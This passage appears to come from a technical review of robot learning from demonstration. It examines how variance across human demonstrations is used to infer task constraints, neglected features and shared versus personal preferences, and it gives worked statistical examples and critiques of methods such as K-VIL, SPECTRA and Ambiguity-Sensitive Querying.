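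To act in a new situation, the robot moves and rotates each frame's distribution to match where the objects are now. If frame j has its origin at b_j and its orientation given by the matrix A_j, a mean μ_j becomes A_jμ_j + b_j and a covariance Σ_j becomes A_jΣ_jA_jᵀ. The robot then multiplies the distributions from all the frames, which adds their precisions and puts the result closest to the mean of the most precise distribution. With ten demonstrations and three frames, learning typically takes one to three seconds, and computing a movement takes less than a millisecond.

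Calinon tested the method on a two-armed Baxter robot. A user taught it to hold a cup level with one hand and then to hold a sugar cube above the cup with the other. The robot combined the two skills and moved the sugar cube when someone moved the cup. It also followed the minimal intervention principle, yielding to pushes that did not disturb the task.

A simulation in the same paper reveals more about what a demonstrator cares about. A robot with two hands had to follow two moving objects that were sometimes too far apart to reach at once. In some demonstrations, the demonstrator compromised between them, and in others they gave priority to the left or right hand. The robot learned each pattern and reproduced it when the objects followed new paths. Demonstrations can show which target the demonstrator would give up only when the hands cannot reach both.

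According to Calinon, this method is a rudimentary form of inverse optimal control, which infers the objective behind a behaviour. It can learn only objectives that are weighted sums of squared errors. The experimenter must also list the right frames, since a frame missing from the list can't receive any weight.

Multiplying the distributions creates a further problem, because the precision of the result does not depend on whether the frames agree. If the distributions from two equally precise frames are centred 50 cm apart, the robot aims halfway between them and follows that path as strictly as if both were centred there, even if no demonstration went near that point.

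### Constraints on force as well as position

Some tasks depend on how hard a person pushes. Ureche, Umezawa and colleagues, in *Task Parametrization Using Continuous Constraints Extracted from Human Demonstrations* (2015), use variance to find when position matters, when force matters, and relative to which object. They assume that a variable is important if it changes considerably during a demonstration and changes in the same way every time. At each moment, they calculate

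criterion = variance within a short time window − variance across demonstrations,

after putting both variances on a common scale. The variable with the highest score becomes the one to control. When the highest-scoring variable or object changes, the method starts a new stage of the task, so nobody has to divide the demonstrations into stages by hand.

The researchers' main test was grating vegetables and throwing away the remains. They recorded 18 demonstrations with carrots, courgettes and cucumbers, using three arrangements of the grater and bowl. The method measured the reaching and grating movements relative to the grater, and the last movement relative to the bowl. It selected position control while the arm approached the grater, and vertical force control once grating began.

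The researchers compared the learned controller with simple replays of recorded movements. Each replay made five passes over the grater. Replays that controlled only position succeeded on an average of 12% of passes, and replays with a fixed stiffness on 52.5%. The learned controller succeeded on 18 of 20 passes (90%). This large improvement can't be credited entirely to choosing the right constraints, because the learned controller drew on 18 demonstrations while each replay used only one, and the learned controller's four runs all used the same vegetable.

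The second task was to push a battery against a spring and lift it out of a charging stand. The criterion clearly separated pushing from lifting along two of the object's three axes, but it did not show which axes mattered most. On the third axis, which ran sideways, force and torque scored about equally, although the researchers regarded both as reactions to pulling the battery out. Because a by-product of an essential action can be as consistent as the action itself, they had to add an analysis of which variables influenced which. This left only one direction in which the robot needed to control force.

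Ureche and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion doesn't directly apply when a lack of change is important, such as keeping a force at zero. The level coffee cup seems to be such a case. Its tilt varies little within or between trips, so the two variances nearly cancel and tilt gets a score close to zero. A method that uses only variance across demonstrations would keep the cup level, but it would also hold an idle hand still if the hand had rested on the table every time. A learner cannot avoid both mistakes with these two variances alone, because both are low for the cup and the idle hand.

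### From spread to points, lines and curves

*K-VIL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses the shape of the spread across demonstrations as well as its size. It learns from videos of people handling objects. It tracks many points on each object and selects a few keypoints whose positions the robot should control. To pour from a kettle, for example, the robot must place the spout at a point above the cup's rim and keep the bottom of the kettle on a curve that determines how far it tilts.

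For each candidate point, the system collects its positions at the same stage of every video, measured from another object such as the cup. It finds the three perpendicular directions in which these positions vary most, second most and least, and divides the standard deviation in each direction by the size of the object. Comparing the results with two thresholds gives the type of constraint:

- If the spread is small in all three directions, the keypoint has to reach a fixed point.
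- If the spread is large in one direction and small in the other two, the keypoint may lie anywhere on a line.
- If the spread is large in two directions and small in the third, the keypoint may lie anywhere on a plane.

A separate procedure looks for curves and curved surfaces among the points that fit none of these. Averaging the demonstrated positions instead can be misleading. If the bottom of the kettle may be anywhere along an arc, the average lies inside the arc, where the bottom should never be.

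The system needs at least three videos to learn a line and four to learn a plane, since two points always lie on some line and three on some plane. It considers curves and curved surfaces only with more than ten videos. A single video provides no variation to analyse, so the system uses a rule of thumb that fixes the object's whole pose relative to the other object.

Gao and colleagues report that a humanoid robot reproduced several everyday tasks, including in cluttered scenes and with objects of different shapes. Videos are easier to collect than hand-guided recordings, but the constraints still depend on what the people in the videos happened to vary. If they all held the kettle unnecessarily high above the cup, the system would learn that height as part of the task.

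### Grading other robots by learned constraints

A robot may complete a task clumsily, for instance by pushing a peg against the edge of a hole before it slides in. *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) uses learned constraints to measure such differences in execution. Its system, SPECTRA, works out how tightly each of 30 successful demonstrations of a task controls the positions of the objects and the gripper relative to one another. It then scores other performances of the task from 0 to 1.

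The position and orientation of one object relative to another can vary in six independent ways, three movements and three rotations. SPECTRA converts rotations into the distance that points on the object would move, which depends on the object's shape, so it can compare all six in metres. At each stage, it treats a direction as constrained if its standard deviation across the demonstrations is below 4 mm. Departures reduce the score only if they fall outside the normal range of the demonstrations.

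The demonstrations came from scripts running in a simulator, so the researchers could work out how many directions should be constrained at each stage. Across seven tasks, SPECTRA found the right number in 166 of 176 checks, or 94.3%. The researchers had chosen the 4 mm threshold because it performed best on these checks. Raising it to 9 mm reduced accuracy to 75%.

The checks measured whether SPECTRA could find what was consistent, not whether it could find what was necessary. The researchers counted a direction as constrained if contact, a joint, the grasp or the script fixed it, so a quirk of the script could count as a correct constraint. In simulation, the script gripped a cube within 0.2 mm of its centre, and successful runs scored 0.99 on average. When a real robot stacked cubes successfully but gripped them 4 to 7 mm off centre, it averaged 0.95. The researchers attribute the lost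 points to grasps.

Genua and colleagues also compared SPECTRA's scores with ratings from fifteen people, who judged 105 performances by robots that had learned the tasks in other ways. The correlation with the average ratings was 0.81 for SPECTRA, 0.50 for a measure of task progress, and 0.28 for a model that judged the videos. Among the 81 successful performances, SPECTRA's correlation fell to 0.61 but was still higher than those of the other measures, including how short or how smooth the robot's path was.

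This is good evidence that consistent geometry is related to what people regard as careful work, but the relationship varies between tasks. Among successful performances, the correlation was 0.89 for placing a sphere and only 0.22 for closing a drawer. Smoothness, which SPECTRA does not measure, was a better predictor of the drawer-closing ratings.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained robots on the 100 highest-scoring of 180 human-controlled demonstrations. The robots succeeded in nine of ten attempts on each of two tasks, compared with five and six of ten after training on 100 randomly chosen demonstrations. The researchers did only one training run per method and task, so the difference could partly be due to chance.

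SPECTRA can also learn conditions that have nothing to do with success. Genua and colleagues suggest that if every demonstration placed a can with its label facing the user, that orientation would become a constraint, and the scores would reflect the user's preference. SPECTRA would also learn a constraint if the demonstrator had no preference but always picked up the can in the same way. A good method that was missing from the demonstrations would score lower because it was unfamiliar.

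### How much a few demonstrations reveal about spread

All these methods estimate spread from a small number of performances. For independent data that follow a normal distribution, (n − 1) times the sample variance divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution gives the range of true variances compatible with an observed sample variance.

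| Number of demonstrations | 95% interval for the true variance, as a multiple of the sample variance | Average estimated precision, as a multiple of the true precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 to 13.9 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.42 to 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 0.56 to 2.2 | 1.13 |
| 30 | 0.63 to 1.8 | 1.07 |

With four demonstrations, as for each hand in the sugar task, a feature that seems very consistent could have a true variance nearly 14 times the estimate. Precision is the inverse of variance, and taking the inverse exaggerates the effect of variances that come out too small by chance. As the last column shows, the estimated precision with four demonstrations is on average three times the true value, so a robot that uses it as a weight will tend to enforce the feature too strictly.

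Comparing two features is harder still. If two independent features have the same true variance, then with four demonstrations there is a one in twenty chance that one feature's sample variance will be more than 15 times the other's. With seven demonstrations that ratio falls to about 6, and with 30 to about 2. So with seven demonstrations, a threefold difference in variance is weak evidence that two features really differ. The narrow band in the bucket task is more convincing than a single comparison, because it appeared in every direction just as the robot was grasping the bucket.

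Gaussian mixture models reduce the problem by combining information from neighbouring time steps, though those steps are far from independent. Seven recordings of 100 steps contain 700 data points, but a demonstrator who held the bucket a little to the left at step 40 probably also did so at step 41. The model for the hands' path in the bucket task had 146 adjustable numbers, all estimated from seven performances. Demonstrations made in quick succession may also resemble one another, which would make the intervals in the table too narrow.

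SPECTRA is less accurate when it has few demonstrations. It found the right number of constraints in 96% of checks with 70 demonstrations, 92.6% with ten, and only 82.4% with five. Five demonstrations can differ from their average in at most four independent directions, just as two points can vary only along a line. At least two of the six directions therefore show no variation, and SPECTRA treats them as constrained whether or not the task requires it.

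### Variation is different from missing information

A wide band around a path may mean that the demonstrations differed or that the robot had few demonstrations to learn from. Jaquier and colleagues point out that the band represents variation among the demonstrations in Gaussian mixture regression and in kernelised movement primitives, a related way of learning paths, whereas in Gaussian process regression it represents the uncertainty of the model's prediction.

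A Gaussian process starts with a range of possible paths and narrows it where there are data. Its uncertainty depends on where along the path the cup was observed and on the assumed noise. Once the model's assumptions are fixed, the positions recorded at those points do not affect it. Suppose the variance for the cup's position is 100 cm² before any demonstrations, and the assumed noise variance is 0.5 cm². After five passes by the vase, the variance for the average position there is about 0.1 cm², and it would be the same if the passes were as spread out as 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 cm. Beyond the vase, where nobody has carried the cup, the variance rises back towards 100 cm².

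More demonstrations reduce only the uncertainty about the average position. After 500 passes by the vase, that uncertainty would fall to about 0.001 cm², but the person's path would still vary by 0.5 cm². The robot may have room to choose its own path where the demonstrations vary widely, but it should be careful or ask for a demonstration where it has none. Jaquier and colleagues mention earlier work in which robots requested demonstrations in unexplored regions.

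Using the wrong measure of variation can make a robot too loose or too strict. If it takes a Gaussian process's uncertainty to mean that variation is acceptable, it will move most freely where it has the least data. Gaussian mixture regression can make it too strict, because far from the data the method's predicted variance stays the same as that of the nearest Gaussian. If the demonstrations were consistent near the end, the robot will allow just as little variation beyond the region they covered.

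Jaquier and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use the average path and the variation from Gaussian mixture regression as the starting assumptions of a Gaussian process, then add points that the path must pass through. In an example with five drawings of the letter B, the band around the predicted path shrinks almost to nothing at the added points and widens to the demonstrated variation elsewhere. A robot can therefore hit a new target precisely and stay flexible where the demonstrations varied. But the model no longer uses the original recordings as observations, so the band does not widen just because a region has no demonstrations. Beyond the end of the drawings, it still reflects the variation in their last part.

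## Robots that ask about inconsistent features

A robot that treats every widely varying feature as incidental will sometimes ignore something its teacher cares about. The person with the coffee cup, for example, cared about the laptop but neglected it while keeping the cup level. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot ask about a widely varying feature before ignoring it.

### Why people vary features they care about

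People can attend to only a few things at once, so a demonstrator with several aims will usually neglect some of them. Some features are also hard to control, so someone steering a robot arm with a joystick may want the cup upright and still tilt it on every trip. A feature may also vary because it didn't matter in those surroundings. If the laptop is at the far end of the table, every path is safe, so the person has no reason to keep a particular distance from it.

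A reminder helps someone who forgot about the laptop, but it won't help someone who can't hold the cup level. Merker and colleagues point out that the setup of the training environment may also keep some features constant throughout the demonstrations, rather than make them vary. A robot that looks for high spread won't detect those features.

### Finding the neglected features

Merker and colleagues call their method Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying. It scores a trajectory τ by a weighted sum of its features, and gives each feature φᵢ its own attention parameter βᵢ as well as a weight wᵢ:

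probability of τ ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(τ)).

The robot can infer only the product of β and w from demonstrations, so it first identifies the features the person did not reliably act on, without trying to determine whether the cause was neglect or indifference.

The researchers simulate demonstrators to learn how much spread to expect. Each of the four features can be attended to or ignored, which gives 16 combinations. For each combination, a simulated person with a β of 80 for the attended features and zero for the others gives a pool of 20 demonstrations. Each feature is therefore attended to in eight pools and ignored in eight. The researchers draw ten demonstrations from a pool, calculate the feature's variance, and repeat this 500 times. They then fit one chi-squared distribution to the variances from pools where the feature is attended to and another to those from pools where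 it is ignored.

The robot uses these two reference distributions to compare every possible set of ignored features. The probability of a set is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of each observed variance, and the robot picks the most probable set.

The five cups of coffee illustrate the calculation. Suppose careless carrying would produce the same variances as before (50, 25, 15 and 120), attentive carrying would produce variances of 1, 1, 3 and 20, and the sample variances follow scaled chi-squared distributions with four degrees of freedom.

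| Feature | Observed variance | Expected if attended | Expected if ignored | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 940 to 1 for attended |
| Sideways position | 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 240 to 1 for attended |
| Height | 12.5 | 3 | 15 | 31 to 1 for ignored |
| Distance from laptop | 112.5 | 20 | 120 | 330 to 1 for ignored |

If all 16 sets start out equally probable, the set containing height and laptop distance ends up with a probability of 96%. That set is correct, since the person neglected one of these features and did not care about the other.

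Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the variances are independent given which features the person attended to. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated. If lifting the cup higher also tends to move it further from the laptop, the two variances will rise together, and the robot will count nearly the same evidence twice.

Before any of this, a language model removes features that are unlikely to matter. For example, distance from an apple on the table will vary widely across demonstrations because nobody cares about it, and asking about it would waste the person's time. Extra features also slow the calculation, since four more would raise the number of sets from 16 to 256. The researchers describe the task to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and ask about each feature in turn. They tell it to keep a feature only if most people would expect a robot that ignored it to cause obvious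 trouble fairly often, and to drop the feature if the case is unclear.

The filter therefore helps distinguish neglect from indifference, but it relies on what people usually want. If someone minds having coffee carried over their stamp album, the model may well drop that feature, and the robot will never ask about it.

### Asking for more demonstrations

The robot next names the features it has found, using a fixed template such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". It then asks for further demonstrations that take those features into account.

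The question ideally changes the person's attention without changing their preferences. In the quadratic model of caring, where the variance is 1/(2βw), suppose the question raises β for the laptop to 1. If the variance of the distance then falls from 112.5 to 5, w must be 0.1. If the variance stays at 112.5, w is only 0.0044, and the person hardly cares. The robot has to assume that the question did raise β to 1. Someone who does not care about the laptop may also keep well away from it just because the robot mentioned it.

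Merker and colleagues use spread only to choose the question. They learn the weights w with a version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which relies on averages. The first demonstrations get a high β for the features the person seemed to attend to and a low β for the others. The later demonstrations get the reverse, a high β for the named features and a low β for the rest. Both sets share w, and each contributes to the loss in proportion to its size.

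The reversal matters because people who concentrate on one feature may become careless about others. Suppose the cup tilts by an average of 2 degrees in ten initial demonstrations and 8 degrees in five later ones, when the person is concentrating on the laptop. The average over all fifteen is 4 degrees, so a learner that weighted them equally would underestimate how much the person dislikes tilting. The reweighted learner gives the later tilts little weight. The researchers chose the high and low values of β by testing them on simulated people.

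### Simulated demonstrators

Merker and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated seven-jointed arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. The relevant features were distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height above the table, and how upright the cup was. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of these features, then up to five more that targeted whatever the robot asked about. The researchers then used the true reward to score the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest.

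When the demonstrator ignored one feature, the method did better than asking about random features in all four cases and came close to a version that was told which feature to ask about. When the demonstrator ignored two features, the size of the advantage varied. The robot did well on height above the table from the start, because trajectories that were good for the other three features happened to be good for height too. Neglecting a feature therefore does not always cause a bad result. The method also kept its advantage when the researchers added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions.

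These results show that the procedure works when people behave as the model assumes. The simulated demonstrators followed the formula above, either attending fully to a feature or ignoring it entirely. They also cared about all four relevant features and none of the distractions, and the language model removed the distractions before the robot examined any variances. The robot was therefore never tested with a demonstrator who was indifferent to something most people care about, which is the case the question is meant to resolve.

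### Twelve people and a real arm

In the user study, twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. Each person taught two tasks under three conditions. The target feature was distance from a person in one task and from a laptop in the other. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the rollout condition, it first carried the mug the way it had learned so far. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations per task in each condition.

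| | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in normalised reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Tasks (of 24) in which participants said they emphasised the target feature | 20 | 15 | 23 |
| Tasks in which they emphasised only that feature | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who liked this condition best | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only the demonstrations that followed an explanation improved the learned reward, and the difference from each other condition was significant (p < 0.001). The gain was small, about 2% of the range of true rewards among the test trajectories. Merker and colleagues had also expected explanations to reduce people's workload and be the most popular condition, but the results supported neither hypothesis. Some participants liked the rollout because it gave them a concrete path to correct. One who preferred the unguided condition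 said that knowing what confused the robot meant having to think more.

The main result depends heavily on the reweighting, which the researchers applied only in the explanation condition. Without it, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. With the same reweighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Merker and colleagues argue that the reweighting is justified only after an explanation, because only then has the robot told people what to attend to. This is reasonable, but the study still offers little evidence that the explanations produced better demonstrations. With twelve participants, it could also have missed a real difference.

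Participants' movements suggest that they did shift their attention, though not uniformly. On average, they kept almost the same distance from the target as in the unguided condition. But the standard deviation between participants' average distances rose from 0.022 to 0.099 in the task about the person, and from 0.062 to 0.137 in the task about the laptop. Merker and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the question. Some participants took it as a request to show a safe working distance, while others moved the mug as far away as they could. More attention therefore increased the spread, at least between people. The spread of the other features also grew, as one would expect if people were less careful about them.

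The study did not test whether the robot could detect a real person's neglect, because the robot combined each participant's demonstrations with a fixed initial set and its explanation always named the right feature. The researchers also told participants at the start that all four features mattered and reminded them before each condition, so a robot that always assumed neglect rather than indifference would have been right every time. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether a feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does.

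### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Asking for more demonstrations burdens someone who has already had trouble giving them. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two trajectories and asks which one they prefer. It starts from what it learned from the demonstrations about the features the person attended to, assumes nothing about the weights of neglected features, and expects the weights of irrelevant features to be near zero. It uses this to choose the pair for which the person's answer should be most informative.

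Asking a person to choose between two paths can directly reveal indifference to a feature. Suppose the paths differ only in whether they pass the laptop at 12 cm or 39 cm. In the usual model of such choices, someone with βw = 0.1 per centimetre picks the wider path 94% of the time, while an indifferent person picks each path half the time. A few similar questions would usually be enough to distinguish these two people.

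In simulation, the method did up to 30.8% better than standard preference learning when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the improved starting point and an explanation of what to focus on each significantly improved the learned reward. Comparisons may be especially useful with people who find demonstrating hard. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found in simulations for *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were highly reliable, but less informative when people made many mistakes.

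### Consistent features go unquestioned

Both methods have the robot ask about features with high spread. In the coffee example, the odds are 240 to 1 that the person was attending to the cup's sideways position, so the robot would not ask about it, even though the 10 cm line is only a habit.

The language model might remove the habit by dropping sideways position, since most people would not consider that feature necessary. If it keeps the feature, its weight depends on the person's average position. A habitual line at 10 cm gets a weight of zero if an indifferent person would also average 10 cm. But if the person habitually followed a line at 6 cm, the robot would infer, with a high β, that they like to be near the edge.

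Asking people to compare paths would not correct the mistake, because Merker and colleagues assume that when the robot explains which neglected features to focus on, the person's answer depends only on those features. Under this assumption, a pair of paths that differed only in their distance from the table's edge would provide no information, so the robot would never show it. The robot could occasionally ask about consistent features, but many of those questions would be about things people obviously care about, such as not spilling the coffee.

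### Allowing for what the person could do

If a feature varies because it is hard to control, the robot does not have to ask about it. It can instead consider the person's choice set, which is the set of demonstrations they could have given. Research on choice sets predates Merker and colleagues' method.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging.

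Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider someone who uses a joystick to make a robot arm carry coffee and cannot avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. Suppose the person spills exactly 75%. The robot considers two equally likely rewards, one that subtracts a point for spilling the whole cup and one that adds a point, with partial spills scored in proportion. Let β be 5.

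- If the robot assumes that the person could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, the odds are about 12 to 1 that they wanted to spill the coffee.
- If it assumes that they could only have spilled 75 or 100%, the odds are about 3.5 to 1 that they wanted to keep it in the cup.

Waiting for the person to show the limits of their ability would take too long. If someone with β = 5 can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and the two differ in reward by 1, the chance that they flip it at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore generate alternatives from the demonstrations. They add small random deviations to the path and look for similar paths that would need fewer joystick commands or fewer changes of command. The robot assumes the person could have produced these paths, and learns what made the actual demonstration better.

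Ten students tested the method with a joystick and a seven-jointed arm on three tasks that the researchers had made difficult. In the coffee task, for example, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The method estimated the true reward more accurately than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people can give any demonstration. It also outperformed a version that accounted for only random deviations. The students rated it significantly higher than both alternatives (p < 0.01).

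Jonnavittula and Losey recommend that a robot unsure of what people can do should underestimate it. They prove that when a person always picks their best option, overestimating makes the robot too confident and can lead it to the wrong reward, whereas with underestimating, the worst outcome is that it learns nothing. Freedman and colleagues found almost the opposite effect on confidence in simulated grid worlds, where the robot assumed noisy choices. Overestimating the person's options tended to make the robot less confident than it should have been, and underestimating them could make it overconfident. By far the worst errors occurred when the options the robot assumed only partly overlapped with the ones the person had, and the best option was one that only the robot thought was available. The advice to underestimate may therefore depend on how the robot models mistakes.

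This approach handles neglect and habit poorly. Someone who forgot about the laptop could easily have avoided it, and random deviations from their path would pass it at similar distances, so comparing them with the path would reveal little. A habit could look deliberate. If distance from the 10 cm line is one of the features, nearly every random deviation will follow the line less closely than the person did, and the robot will infer that they were trying to follow it.

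A robot can also measure difficulty directly. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known goal and estimated a single β for all features from how well people pursued it. In a study of seven people navigating a grid with slippery controls, the fitted β led to better rewards than a default value of 1 when the robot learned from demonstrations. They found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, because overestimating makes the robot take mistakes for deliberate choices.

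One could do the same for a single feature by asking the person to keep the cup a set distance from the laptop. But the request would make them think about the laptop, so the test would measure how well they can control the distance, not how much attention they pay to it unprompted.

### Using language to rule features out

A person can also tell the robot what matters while demonstrating the task. Hwang and colleagues have a robot hand over a coffee mug. They describe each moment with 19 numbers, which give the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the positions of the objects and the person. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of these numbers are relevant. In other methods, people mark the relevant objects themselves.

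During training, the learner adds random noise to each number marked as irrelevant and is penalized if the reward changes. The reward can still depend on a number that the language model has wrongly marked as irrelevant, if the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence. When the markings came from the language model, deleting the irrelevant numbers worked poorly, but the penalty still helped.

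When an instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what the person meant. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Clarifying vague instructions this way also raised the F1 score of the markings from 0.67 to 0.78, compared with 0.88 for instructions that were clear from the start. The F1 score combines the share of marked numbers that were relevant with the share of relevant numbers that were marked.

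Hwang and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier ways of combining language with demonstrations by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. They also tested it on 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave with a real robot arm. The gap between the trajectories it chose and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller than the earlier method's, and 59.4% smaller when the researchers supplied perfect markings.

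An instruction can rule out a feature that is consistent across demonstrations, which a question about inconsistent features cannot do. If the person with the cup says "Keep it level and away from the laptop", the learner has reason to ignore the 10 cm line, however closely the person follows it. But the instruction has to mention everything that matters. In these experiments, the researchers chose the preference first and wrote the instruction from it, so even the vague instructions left out only part of the wording. Someone who forgets about the laptop while carrying the coffee may also forget to mention it, and the learner would then train itself to ignore the laptop.

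## Data from many demonstrators

If someone always carries coffee along the same path, watching them make more trips across the same table won't show whether the task requires that path. Watching a second person may help, because if they take a different path and the coffee arrives just as full, the first path was unnecessary. Datasets for robot learning often combine recordings from several people, so a learner can separate how much each person varies between demonstrations from how much people differ from one another.

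### Variation within and between people

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each carry a cup across the same table three times. The learner measures the four features from the earlier example and the direction of the cup's handle, where 90 degrees means it points right.

| Feature | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average variance within a person | Variance of the three people's averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt (degrees) | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
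| Handle direction (degrees) | 89, 90, 91 | 90, 92, 91 | 91, 89, 90 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Sideways position (cm) | 9, 10, 11 | 21, 19, 20 | 14, 16, 15 | 1 | 25 |
| Distance from laptop (cm) | 14, 15, 16 | 20, 19, 21 | 39, 41, 40 | 1 | 175 |
| Height (cm) | 8, 12, 16 | 10, 18, 14 | 20, 12, 16 | 16 | 4 |

Each average comes from only three trips, so the three averages would differ slightly even if everyone behaved alike. Chance alone would give them a variance of about a third of the variance within a person. For tilt, that is 0.33, exactly the variance the learner observes, so nothing suggests that the three people tilt the cup differently. For sideways position, the variance expected from chance is also 0.33, but the observed variance is 25, so each person clearly follows their own line.

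Tilt is steady both within and across people, so it seems to be a shared requirement. Sideways position is steady within each person but differs across people, so it looks like personal style. Height varies a lot within each person, so either the task doesn't constrain it or everybody neglects it.

The learner has to track who made each recording. If it pooled all nine trips, sideways position would have a variance of 19.5 and height a variance of 15, so it would infer that people control height more closely, even though each person's sideways position varies much less than their height.

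### When the natural reading is wrong

Suppose all three people once worked in the same café, where the manager taught them to point the handle to the right. None of them cares about it now, but the learner would still treat the handle's direction as a requirement, like tilt, because a habit that everyone shares is as consistent across demonstrations as a requirement.

Suppose also that Chloe stays 40 cm from the laptop because she worries about spills, while Ana's and Ben's distances follow from their usual routes. The learner would class laptop distance as style, like sideways position, because it can't tell a preference that only one person holds from a quirk.

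Recording more people helps with a shared habit only if some of them lack it. If nine people in ten are right-handed, the chance that ten randomly chosen demonstrators are all right-handed is 35%, and with twenty it is 12%. Colleagues in one laboratory are not a random sample, and they may all have learned the task from the same person. Recording more people can also make matters worse for Chloe, who is one of three demonstrators here but might be one of a hundred in a larger dataset.

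*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation that shows how a learner can mistake something all the demonstrators avoid for something forbidden. Two simulated experts crossed a 36-cell grid from one corner to the opposite corner. One preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. The learner received ten paths from each expert, shuffled and unlabelled. It had to sort the paths into two groups, infer each group's preferences, and find the cells forbidden to both.

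The method considers every cell that nobody visited as a possible constraint. It uses maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which divides probability among all the possible paths, and forbidding a cell removes the paths that cross it. If ten equally good paths lead to the goal and two of them cross an unvisited cell, forbidding that cell raises the probability of each remaining path from 1/10 to 1/8. The observed paths become more probable whether the cell is water or just a place where nobody happened to go. To limit how often it forbids harmless cells, the method forbids a cell only if the improvement exceeds a threshold.

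The learner found the water but also forbade several ordinary cells that neither expert had visited. Shah and colleagues point out that if the threshold is too low, the method will treat cells that the experts merely disliked as forbidden. Sorting the paths by expert helped it only slightly in finding the forbidden cells. Over 50 runs, the F1 score was 0.907 with two groups and 0.891 when the method treated all the paths as coming from one kind of expert.

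Habit would weaken this inference further. If people chose afresh among the ten paths on every trip, the chance that all 20 trips would miss the cell would be about 1%, so its absence from the data would be evidence that the task rules it out. But if two people each chose a route once and then repeated it, the 20 trips would contain only two independent choices, and the chance would be 64%. The number of people therefore matters more than the number of recordings for inferring what the task rules out.

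### Splitting the reward into a task and a strategy

Variation between people can be large even when they follow the same instructions. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, cite earlier work in which airline pilots carried out a set flight plan so differently that it was more practical to learn from one recording and discard the rest. Their own method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation, tries to use all the recordings by assuming that

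reward for strategy i = task reward + αᵢ × (strategy reward i).

All demonstrators share the task reward, and αᵢ sets the weight of the strategy reward. A neural network represents each reward. The networks learn through adversarial training, in which a discriminator learns to tell the demonstrations from the robot's attempts while the robot learns to make its attempts indistinguishable from the demonstrations. A penalty pushes the strategy rewards towards zero, so anything the strategies have in common tends to move into the task reward.

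To see how this penalty affects the two problem cases, consider a simplified version in which the data fix each person's total weight on a feature, every αᵢ is 1, and the penalty is the square of the strategy part. The penalty is then smallest when the task part is the average of the three people's totals.

- Ana, Ben and Chloe each behave as if they gave the handle's direction a weight of 3. The task part is 3 and the strategy parts are all zero, so the café habit becomes part of the task.
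- Ana and Ben give distance from the laptop a weight of zero, and Chloe gives it 3. The task part is 1, and the strategy parts are −1, −1 and 2. Most of Chloe's preference becomes strategy, and a third of it becomes part of everybody's task.

Each person's total is still correct, so a robot could imitate all three of them faithfully. The mistake would matter if the robot used the task reward alone, for instance when working for someone new.

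Chen and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots. One balanced a pendulum on a cart using 20 strategies, such as leaning it slightly left or right, and the other moved forward by hopping or crawling. The learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one for the pendulum and 0.943 for the moving robot. A standard method that learned one reward from all the strategies reached 0.51 and 0.89. This is strong evidence that separating the task reward from the strategy rewards can recover a common goal when the data contain one. The strategy rewards were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.779 for the pendulum.

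The researchers also had ten people guide a robot arm through table tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each of three strokes, the robot hit 83% of the balls. When the researchers altered the recordings so that the ball was not returned, the learned task reward gave them lower scores, so it had learned something about what counts as success.

### Demonstrators who differ and make mistakes

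Multi-Style Reward Distillation assumes that all demonstrators are nearly optimal at the task. *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) drops this assumption but keeps the same split. It assumes that each person uses one strategy, so the learner can label each strategy by who demonstrated it.

Their method first learns a rough reward and a way of acting from each person's recordings. It then adds increasing amounts of random noise to those actions and fits an S-shaped curve to the decline in performance. The learner can use this decline to infer what better performance would look like. Finally, the method fits one shared task reward and a separate strategy reward for each person to all the curves at once. One penalty keeps the strategy rewards small, and another term pushes them apart so that each gives higher scores to its own person's recordings.

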